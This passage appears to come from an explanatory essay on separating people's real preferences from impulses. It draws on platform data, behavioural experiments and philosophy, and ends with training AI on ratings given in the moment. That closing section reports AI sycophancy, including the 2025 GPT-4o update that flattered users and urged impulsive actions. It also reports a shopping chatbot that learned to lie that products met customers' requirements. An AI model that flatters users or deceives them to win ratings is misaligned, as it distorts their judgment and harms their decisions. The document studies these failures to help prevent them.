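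Their model is a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. A user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

$$\mu + \sum_{t'<t}\Big[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ is a background rate and the sum covers all earlier sessions, at times $t'$. On average, a session directly triggers $\alpha_1$ further visits through temptation and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The decay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how fast each effect fades, with $\beta_1 > \beta_2$ because the effect of temptation fades faster.

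The table uses decay rates of 4 and 1, as in most of the paper's simulations, and assumes the unit of time is a day. It shows how much one session adds to the rate of visits per day.

| Session | Immediately | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting ($\alpha_1=0.4$, $\alpha_2=0.1$) | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Useful ($\alpha_1=0.1$, $\alpha_2=0.4$) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Each session directly triggers half a visit on average, so the sessions can be distinguished by when return visits happen, but not by how many there are. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the timing determines all the parameters if the decay rates differ, the sessions cover a wide enough variety of content, and what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. A platform breaks the last condition if it saves its most tempting posts for people who have stayed away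 for a while.

They tested the method only on simulated users. The estimates of what the user found tempting and useful were very poor when the two decay rates were equal, and improved as the difference between the rates grew. One of these tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data, so a platform would have to pool data from similar people, as the paper suggests.

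Even with unlimited data, the method could only distinguish an influence that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Agarwal and colleagues treat the slow one as utility, but a habit can also last. They do not model long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their last visit was like. The method could also undervalue useful content, since someone who finds clear instructions for fixing a tap may have no reason to come back. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect the method to work better on average than relying on engagement, even if the model is only roughly right.

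### Asking people what they want to see

A platform can also ask users what they want to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter, now X, showed people with what they said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension, and the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. Participants then judged the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

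| Outcome | Algorithm compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when this algorithm orders their tweets. An analyst who relied on time spent would conclude that users clearly preferred the algorithm's selection. When asked, users preferred it only slightly overall, and for political tweets they preferred the recent ones.

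Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier and less angry than those in the algorithm's timeline. They also showed less political hostility, almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common.

Milli and colleagues contrast this with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preferences reduced the share of posts from the user's own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side partly on purpose. If so, the survey correctly recorded a preference that many people wish others didn't have. But people may also be biased when they answer surveys, and the answers don't show which explanation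 is right.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and some participants may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Saying in a survey that they want to see a tweet also doesn't commit people to reading it, so they can say yes to more serious reading than they would ever have time for.

Another approach is to ask people how they feel after going without something. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments, including work by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in which people induced to stay off social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. This is reason to doubt that all their time online served their goals. But people have goals other than happiness. Someone may read upsetting posts every evening to follow a war in the country where her parents live, and stand by that choice even if a week offline would cheer her up.

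### Choosing before the temptation arrives

Advance choices come closer to ordinary decisions, because people have to live with the result. Anwar and colleagues mention a study by Milkman and colleagues of an online DVD rental service, which compared the films customers added to their queues with the order in which they watched and returned them. The two differed, as with the person who kept *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched for four months. That person eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight with few alternatives, so ordering the film may have expressed a real preference that was usually outweighed by the appeal of the alternatives.

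Laboratory experiments can have people make the same choice twice, once in advance and once when the consequences are immediate. Earlier experiments mostly used money, which is a poor test of present bias because someone who receives \$20 today need not spend it today. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people allocate tedious work between dates, and ran a parallel study with money. They found considerably more present bias in the choices about work than in those about money, which showed very little inconsistency.

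To see how such choices reveal present bias, suppose someone must do 50 tasks, some today and the rest next week, and that doing $e$ tasks in a day is as unpleasant as $e^2$. She doesn't discount the future apart from a present-bias factor $\beta$. If she decides a week in advance, both days are in the future and she splits the work 25 and 25. If she decides today, she does $e_1$ tasks now and leaves $e_2$ for later so as to minimize

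$$e_1^2 + \beta e_2^2, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \beta = \frac{e_1}{e_2}$$

If she does 22 tasks and leaves 28, then $\beta \approx 0.79$. The estimate depends on how quickly the work becomes unpleasant. If the cost rises as $e^3$, the same choice gives $\beta = (22/28)^2 \approx 0.62$. An experimenter can measure how quickly the cost rises by varying the exchange rate, so that someone who puts off ten tasks must do, say, eight or twelve later.

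People may also change their plans because they misjudged the work. In a discussion paper, Breig, Gibson and Shrader separate present bias from optimism by telling people what they chose in the past. The results rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and are consistent with optimism. Which choice better reveals a person's preferences depends on why the plan changed. If a worker put off tasks because they were immediate, an analyst who wants her long-run preferences should rely on her advance choice. If she planned 25 tasks because she thought they would be easier than they are, her later choice is better informed.

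The way experimenters pay people can also hide part of the bias. To keep costs down, they often carry out only one of a person's choices, picked at random, so no single choice is certain to take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or just before the work began. The workers were far more present-biased when their choice was certain to take effect. Shoppers know they will get what they pay for, so experiments with random payment may underestimate how strongly temptation affects them.

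### Asking for fewer options

A person's request to have a temptation taken away provides evidence that isn't available from an advance choice alone. In the theory of menu choice, people may make such a request because they expect to give in or because resisting is unpleasant. In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) tested which reason is more common.

Participants earned money in a tedious attention task. The temptation was to give up some of those earnings to read a sensational personal story by someone else in the room. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice whether to read it, and mandatory reading. Someone who expects to give in should value the choice no more than mandatory reading, while someone who expects to resist with effort should rank no access first, the choice second and mandatory reading last.

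Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked the arrangements like someone who resists with effort. Only 2.5 percent ranked them like someone who expects to give in. A random draw influenced which arrangement each person got, so some people who preferred no access had to face the choice anyway. Only one of those with the resisting ranking read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the other participants.

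An analyst who looked only at who read the story would have missed the people who resisted the temptation to read it but would have preferred not to have access to it. A smoking ban could likewise help former smokers who would never have smoked again, by making it easier for them to abstain.

But some of these people may not have been tempted. Someone with no interest in the story should be indifferent between no access and a choice. If she has to rank the arrangements, happens to put no access first, and then doesn't read the story, she will look like someone who resisted it with effort. Toussaert's participants could declare ties, which reduces this problem. They also did worse at the task when the story was available, which suggests that resisting it took some effort.

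Random error can produce demand for commitment on a larger scale. Suppose a shopkeeper offers customers a free contract that fines them \$5 if they buy crisps this week. None of them has a self-control problem, so the contract only limits their flexibility and is worth −\$1 to them on average. But they misjudge its value by a random amount with a standard deviation of \$5. About 42 percent will then accept the contract, and 27 percent will still take it if it costs \$2.

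Researchers can check this by also offering the opposite contract, which fines people for *not* buying crisps. If random error explains the demand, this contract should be equally popular, and some people will accept both. If temptation explains it, few people should want to be pushed toward the crisps. Carrera and colleagues, in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, find that demand for commitment partly reflects noise. But in *Working over Time*, people's present bias in allocating work helped predict whether they wanted a binding commitment, so the demand isn't only noise.

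Refusing a commitment is weak evidence in the other direction, because the person may not expect to give in. Breig and colleagues suggest that optimism helps explain why so few people accept commitments.

### How long a choice takes

Response times can show how strongly someone leans toward an option. In a standard model of quick decisions, a person gathers noisy evidence for and against an option until it reaches a threshold. Let $m$ be the average pull toward the option per second and $a$ the height of the threshold, on a scale where the noise has a variance of 1 per second. If $P$ is the probability of choosing the option, then

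$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2am \qquad\quad \text{Average time} = \frac{a}{m}\,(2P-1)$$

The left-hand equation is the Boltzmann formula with the threshold in place of $\beta$. Choices alone reveal only the product $am$, just as they reveal only the product of $\beta$ and value, but decision times can separate $a$ from $m$. Suppose two people each buy crisps on 70 percent of evenings, but one takes four times as long to decide. The slower person then has a pull half as strong and a threshold twice as high. She likes the crisps less but buys them as often because she is more careful.

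This works only if the two people's evidence is equally noisy and the analyst can subtract the time spent on other things, such as finding a wallet. More importantly, $m$ measures whatever moves the choice, including cravings. If the person buys much faster when the display is in view than on evenings when it is covered, they may be acting on impulse. But habitual choices can also be fast, and the display may have made the crisps more attractive, which would speed up the choice because people decide quickly when one option is clearly better.

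Online, a long pause is even harder to interpret. Twitter's algorithm counted lingering on a tweet for two minutes as engagement. But a user may instead pause because they are unsure whether an item is worth opening, a kind of hesitation studied in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024).

### Combining the evidence

| Evidence | What it adds | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
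| Ratings | A judgment made after the moment of choice | Lingering temptation, self-image |
| Return visits | Effects that outlast the session | Habit, addiction, needs met in one visit |
| Surveys | Views on items the person might never choose | Self-image, fatigue, answers that cost nothing |
| Advance choices | The same decision without immediate temptation | Optimism, unrealistic ambitions |
| Commitments | The cost of resisting, even for people who never give in | Random error, failure to foresee temptation |
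| Response times | The strength of the pull, separate from caution | Cravings, habits, distractions |

Combining several kinds of evidence is more useful when they have different weaknesses. Suppose the person in the crisps example gives the crisps a low rating, chooses fruit for tomorrow and pays the shopkeeper not to sell them crisps. The rating might reflect self-image, the choice of fruit might reflect optimism and the payment might be a random error, but it would be a coincidence if all three errors made the person seem to want to avoid crisps.

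However, all three pieces of evidence come from calm moments, when the person is thinking about the crisps rather than looking at them. If people undervalue the pleasure of a snack in such moments, all three will reflect that mistake. Their agreement is good evidence of what the person wants when calm, but we still need a normative assumption to put those wishes ahead of what the person wants in front of the display.

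## Using what people endorse on reflection

An analyst could let people decide which of their own desires count as preferences. On this proposal, an impulse is a desire that the person would disown. A shopper's urge to buy crisps on seeing a display is an impulse if they wish it didn't move them, and a preference if they are content to be moved by it. Philosophers disagree about what disowning a desire involves, and economists have run experiments in which people judge their own earlier choices.

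### What it takes to disown a desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire to smoke, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or lack some desire. He considered *second-order volitions* the important ones. In these, someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. If an analyst asked whether he would like to have the craving, his yes would be misleading, so it is better to ask whether he wants the craving to decide what he does.

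Frankfurt's three addicts may all take the same dose on the same days, but they differ in whether they want to act on their craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is just as dependent but glad of it. According to the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if he lost it. The third addict, the wanton, has conflicting desires and doesn't care which one he acts on, so asking him what he disowns would yield nothing.

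In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that second-order volitions are themselves only desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire, and the fact that it is about a desire doesn't explain why it should win. He proposed distinguishing what a person desires from what she values, meaning what she judges to be good or worthwhile. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath yet see no merit at all in doing so. The two kinds of motivation differ in their source and their role in the person's life, so the same wish to eat can come from hunger, from a judgment about health, or from both.

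In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis defined valuing something as having a second-order desire for it, that is, desiring to desire it. The addict in his example desires a drugged daze but wants to be rid of that desire, so he doesn't value the daze. Lewis added that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. That condition partly answers Watson by giving a second-order desire some authority based on how the person arrived at it.

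The three accounts imply the same thing about most addicts, but they can imply different things about someone who loves romance novels, hides the covers on the train and wishes she preferred Proust.

| Person | Frankfurt | Watson | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Disowns the craving | Disowns it, if he judges the drug not worth taking | Disowns it |
| Willing addict | Endorses it | Endorses it, if he judges his life with the drug good | Endorses it, if he still would after vividly imagining life without the drug |
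| Ashamed reader | Disowns her taste, if she wants it not to move her | Endorses it, if she thinks the novels worth reading and only fears ridicule | Disowns it now, but might not after imagining reading without shame |

The willing addict, who approves of his addiction, is a difficult case because the drug may have produced that approval. An analyst could ask him again after a month without the drug, though by then he may have changed in other ways.

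Watson also contrasts a celibate, who thinks sex has value but abstinence has more, with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Only the celibate believes he gives up something of value by abstaining. An analyst could similarly ask the reader whether she would lose anything if her taste for romance novels vanished overnight. If she says yes, her shame probably isn't a judgment that the novels are worthless.

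### Asking people to revise their choices

An analyst can apply the proposal by stating a principle, showing the person the choices that conflict with it, and asking what they would change. In the crisps example, the principle might be that seeing the display shouldn't affect whether the person buys. Each answer supports a different interpretation of the twenty evenings.

| Answer | Reading it supports |
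|---|---|
| Keep the principle and undo purchases made with the display visible | The display triggers impulses |
| Keep the principle and buy more often when the cloth is on | The cloth makes the person forget |
| Drop the principle and keep the choices | The display changes what the person wants |
| Keep both | None, because the conflict remains |

Since the purchases fit the first three readings equally well, the answer adds something that they could not.

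Economists have tried this with choices between gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity, which means that if you choose A over B and B over C, you also choose A over C. People saw each rule as a diagram of colored circles and decided whether to have it applied to their choices or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. On average, about 85 percent accepted each of the six standard rules and about 10 percent accepted each opposite.

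The participants then made choices in 33 gambling problems designed to reveal violations of the rules. Wanting to follow a rule did not make them more likely to follow it. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change either, both or neither.

| Response to a conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
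| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Other | 3% | 11% |

The overall figure of 47 percent combines very different results for different rules. People changed their choices in 66 percent of conflicts with transitivity, but only 34 percent of conflicts with *independence*, the rule that mixing both options with the same third gamble shouldn't change which is better. In a follow-up with 500 people online, they changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the rule, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This counts against treating a revision toward the rule as a sign of deeper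 thought.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised toward the standard rule reliably more than toward its opposite only for transitivity and the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The latter requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to also pick A from A and B. For some of the other rules, few people had accepted the opposite, so the comparison was weak. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but revision rates averaged only 21 percent for the rule and 7 percent for its opposite. Beforehand, 51 percent of participants had accepted the opposite rule, so accepting a rule in such an experiment can mean very little.

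Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about retirement investments rather than abstract rules, and presented the same choices in several ways. For example, students chose between two plans shown once as two-stage gambles and once with the stages combined into a single set of probabilities. Anyone who chose differently the second time saw both choices side by side and said whether it made sense for them to differ. Students could then change either choice, both or neither.

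Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, students revised conflicting choices to make them consistent 46.0 percent of the time, but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9 percent of the time when shown them. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, the share of possible inconsistencies they committed fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students kept choosing differently after turning down a safe investment than when they had never been offered it, so that difference may reflect what they wanted.

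An analyst also needs to know the direction of the revisions, since either choice could be the mistake. On average, these students moved toward the riskier option. But when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model with a separate term for random error, average risk aversion didn't change reliably, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70 percent. If most of the students were willing to take the risks they were offered, random errors in their first choices would have made them look more cautious than they were.

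The students' explanations are harder to interpret. They attributed 45.7 percent of revisions to an initial mistake and another 38.4 percent to a change in what they wanted, brought about by answering the questions. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the revised choice, arguing that deliberation helped students understand their preferences. But the second explanation is equally consistent with the experiment having created the preference.

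Neither experiment involved temptation. A smoker who wants to quit already sees the conflict, without the help that a student who has misread a gamble may need. Her answer about what she would revise could show which preference she endorses, even if she smokes again an hour later.

### Combining wants with wants about wants

People have many views about their own desires, and these can conflict. In *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem that any reward can explain any behavior, proposed a way to combine them into one utility function. It starts from *partial preferences*, the comparisons people make in their own mental models when they picture two situations that differ in a few respects. Someone might picture an evening with a cigarette and the same evening without one. Armstrong would put these comparisons on a common scale, weight them by how strongly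 the person holds them, and add them up:

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots$$

Each $U_i$ is one partial preference and $w_i$ is its weight. Meta-preferences can raise or lower the weights, or affect how the preferences are combined. When meta-preferences conflict, their own strengths also matter. Default rules cover questions on which the person has no view. Armstrong aims for an adequate summary of the person's values because he doesn't think there is a single correct one.

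Suppose a smoker's craving has a weight of 0.6 and her concern for health 0.4, on the same scale, so smoking wins. If she wants her cravings to count for half as much, the craving's weight falls to 0.3 and quitting wins. But if the analyst judges that wish to be weak and lowers the weight by only a quarter, to 0.45, smoking still wins. The result depends on how the analyst measures the strength of a meta-preference. Measuring that strength by how often she acts on the wish would favor the craving again.

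The order of the corrections can also matter. Suppose an assistant buys crisps whenever a person's desire for them scores above 4.5, and the desire starts at 6. The person has two meta-preferences. She thinks her food cravings should count for half as much as they do. She also thinks she is too hard on herself, and that small pleasures should get 2 extra points.

| Order of correction | After the first | After the second | Assistant |
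|---|---|---|---|
| Halve, then add 2 | 3 | 5 | Orders crisps |
| Add 2, then halve | 8 | 4 | Doesn't order |

The order determines whether the extra points count as part of the craving that she wants to halve. Calculating both corrections from the original score gives $6 - 3 + 2 = 5$, which avoids choosing an order but still favors crisps. If she has no view on whether the extra points should count, the result depends on the analyst's default. A careful analyst would try every order and ask her about the cases where the results differ.

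### Objections to trusting the answer

People may disown a desire because they want to look good. Researchers can reduce this kind of *self-presentation* by keeping answers private and giving them consequences, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did by letting the chosen rules determine payments. A video site could likewise hide whatever a user disowns, so that anyone who disowned something just for show would stop seeing it. The 1.9 percent in the Cornell experiment shows that students didn't make changes merely because someone asked. It doesn't rule out a wish to look consistent, because students whose choices already agreed had nothing to fix. Privacy wouldn't solve the problem for the ashamed reader if she is also trying to impress herself.

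People may also *confabulate*, sincerely giving reasons that had little to do with what moved them. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which participants found the argument against independence more convincing, although in one of the two problems most of them chose as independence requires. Benjamin and colleagues also cite evidence that explaining one's reasoning helps with typical classroom math problems but can worsen decisions that depend on feelings. Recording what people revise is therefore safer than recording why, and so is asking again later. Between the two Cornell sessions, 68.1 percent of students' initial choices agreed, compared with 72.2 percent of their revised ones. The improvement is real but small, and people can also consistently repeat a mistaken story about themselves.

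The framing of the question can matter even more. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the standard rules look too good, partly by placing them next to absurd opposites. They dropped the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules", and showed people all their choices relating to a rule at once. They also displayed the gambles to show why someone might break a rule. In this example, a random draw determines which column pays out.

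| Gamble | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 percent chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42 percent chance of paying €9, compared with 38 percent for the second. A standard rule therefore favors the first. But in the last column, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who expects to regret missing that €30 may have a good reason to take the second.

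Among 237 people, the average rate of accepting a rule was 61 percent. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70 percent were intentional, meaning that the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and 30 percent were mistakes. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Nielsen and Rehbeck, who offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. A preference that appears under only one wording is poor evidence. Analysts can vary the wording at random, present reasons on both sides and rely on the answers that don't change, but they can't be certain that any wording is neutral. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die.

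*Over-strict ideals* are harder to deal with, because the person may be sincere and consistent, and may give the same answer however the question is worded. Watson's man who blames the devil for his desires would always disown them and say that losing them was no loss. An analyst could ask what he would want for a friend with the same desires, or ask the ashamed reader for her opinion halfway through a novel. A difference between the answers would show that the ideal is not the person's only view, but not that it is too strict, and some people would apply it to their friends too.

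That leads to a *regress*. The reader wants not to want romance novels, but she may also want not to be ruled by shame, and then wonder whether that is just an excuse. Frankfurt held that a person can end the regress by committing decisively to one of her desires. Watson's judgments of value need no higher level, but people can doubt their judgments too. In practice, an analyst can keep asking questions until the answers stop changing. The Cornell students' median number of inconsistencies fell from 6 to 2 in the first session and to 1 by the end of the second, so most of them were settling on stable answers. But if the reader's answer keeps changing, someone must decide when to stop, even with a better questionnaire.

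### Whether endorsement replaces normative assumptions

Suppose the person in the crisps example is asked privately, in several wordings, and says they would undo the purchases they made when the display was in view. An analyst could conclude that this answer expresses their preference and the purchases were errors, or that the purchases express their preference and the answer comes from guilt about snacks. Both interpretations can predict the purchases and the answer equally well.

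Relying on endorsement therefore still requires a normative assumption. The analyst assumes that what people say under certain conditions has more authority than what they do, and must also choose those conditions. This assumption is easy to defend for the unwilling addict, who would make it himself, but it could lead a well-meaning assistant to take away the ashamed reader's novels.

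## Training AI on ratings given in the moment

People who rate an AI assistant's answers rarely get a chance to reconsider. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading an answer, and paid raters pick the better of two answers. Developers then use these ratings to train the assistant, so a passing reaction can affect what millions of other people read.

### From a reaction to a changed assistant

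Suppose someone asks an assistant about a plan to open a café. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that it leaves out the rent. When people compare the answers at once, 60 percent prefer the praise. When they compare them again a month later, after trying to carry out the plan, only 40 percent do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the inferred difference in reward between praise and criticism is

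$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx +0.41 \ \text{ from the immediate ratings}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx -0.41 \ \text{ from the later ones}$$

The people and the answers are the same, but the sign has changed.

When developers train the assistant on this reward, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the standard version, training maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \eta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

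where $r(x,y)$ is the inferred reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of that answer before and after training, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$. The table shows how often an assistant that began by giving each answer half the time would end up praising the plan.

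| Penalty $\eta$ | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, training makes the model almost always give the response that a modest majority of raters preferred. Hardly any user would then receive the criticism, although four in ten raters preferred it even at the time.

The reward model also scores answers to prompts that nobody rated, so if raters preferred answers that praised them, it can give praise high scores on other subjects too. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that labels from single sessions reinforce agreement and validation even when these make longer-term outcomes worse.

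### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

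The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and gave no results separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

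OpenAI's tests before the launch had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people prefer praise at first sight, flattery looks like an improvement in such a trial, just as it does in training. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have backed them up. It launched the new version because of the positive feedback from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

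In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if people's later ratings differ from their first ones.

### Whether people regret what they liked

Several experiments confirm that people often like flattery when they receive it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those whose chatbot affirmed them rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They gave all these ratings in the same session, so the experiment shows that flattery can get good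 ratings while changing people's judgment, but it does not show that people later regretted it.

In another experiment, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that these people tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

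But users don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who didn't know which chatbot they were using slightly disliked one instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. They also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, although it was not more sycophantic. The paper suggests that companies may already have matched the level of flattery users prefer. But the level users prefer in a short trial could still be too high for them over a longer period.

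The best evidence on change over time comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a four-week randomized trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend the user, and participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the friendly versions more helpful overall.

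Meanwhile, participants became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, which loosely resembles the separation that researchers find in addiction. The resemblance is only loose because they measured wanting by reported sadness, which rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Compared with the cold versions, the friendly ones also produced only one additional case for every 23 users, so most people in this group would probably have shown the pattern with a cold version too.

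Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real conversations provide some evidence of regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

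| Conversation | Share of thumbs-up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| Might distort beliefs, judgments or actions | Higher |
| User acted on the assistant's words and showed signs of regret | Much lower |
| User adopted a false belief | Higher |

Some users in the middle row sent a romantic message that the assistant had drafted, then complained that it didn't sound like them. Most of those in the last row never discovered their mistake, so they didn't regret it. Waiting for later ratings would therefore miss some of the most harmful answers. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and each one covers a whole conversation, so they can't show whether the same users would have preferred a different answer.

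Few studies directly compare early and late ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot answers from their daily lives and then rate them again an average of 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings, and fell in 32 of those. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The sample is tiny, and most of the conversations were about homework. The second questionnaire also asked whether people would now rate the answer differently, which may have encouraged them to change their ratings.

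### Rating with hindsight

Developers could wait for consequences before asking for a rating, but this is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can hurt them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the consequences instead. Their main test is an online shop:

1. A simulated customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see.
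2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. In the usual method, the customer now judges the service. In the hindsight method, the customer first learns from a simulation whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these judgments, using 10,000 comparisons.

The researchers measured how well customers really did. A product that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one. They then had 200 people shop with help from another model trained in one of the two ways.

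| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: real outcome | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after learning it | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: real outcome | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

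Before people knew the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to claim falsely that products met the requirement, and customers who rate a chatbot immediately can't penalize a lie they haven't discovered.

The simulation helps even when imperfect. A customer's own forecast depends on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise its rating by exaggerating. The simulator predicts how the product will turn out without using the conversation, so exaggerating doesn't help. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own smaller model, the simulated customers' outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

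They also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as raters see more of the future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, what happens after $N$ further steps can change the comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that limit is 9 for an immediate rating, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that raters are Boltzmann-rational about whatever they see, so it doesn't show that hindsight corrects a rater who has the information and is swayed by flattery anyway.

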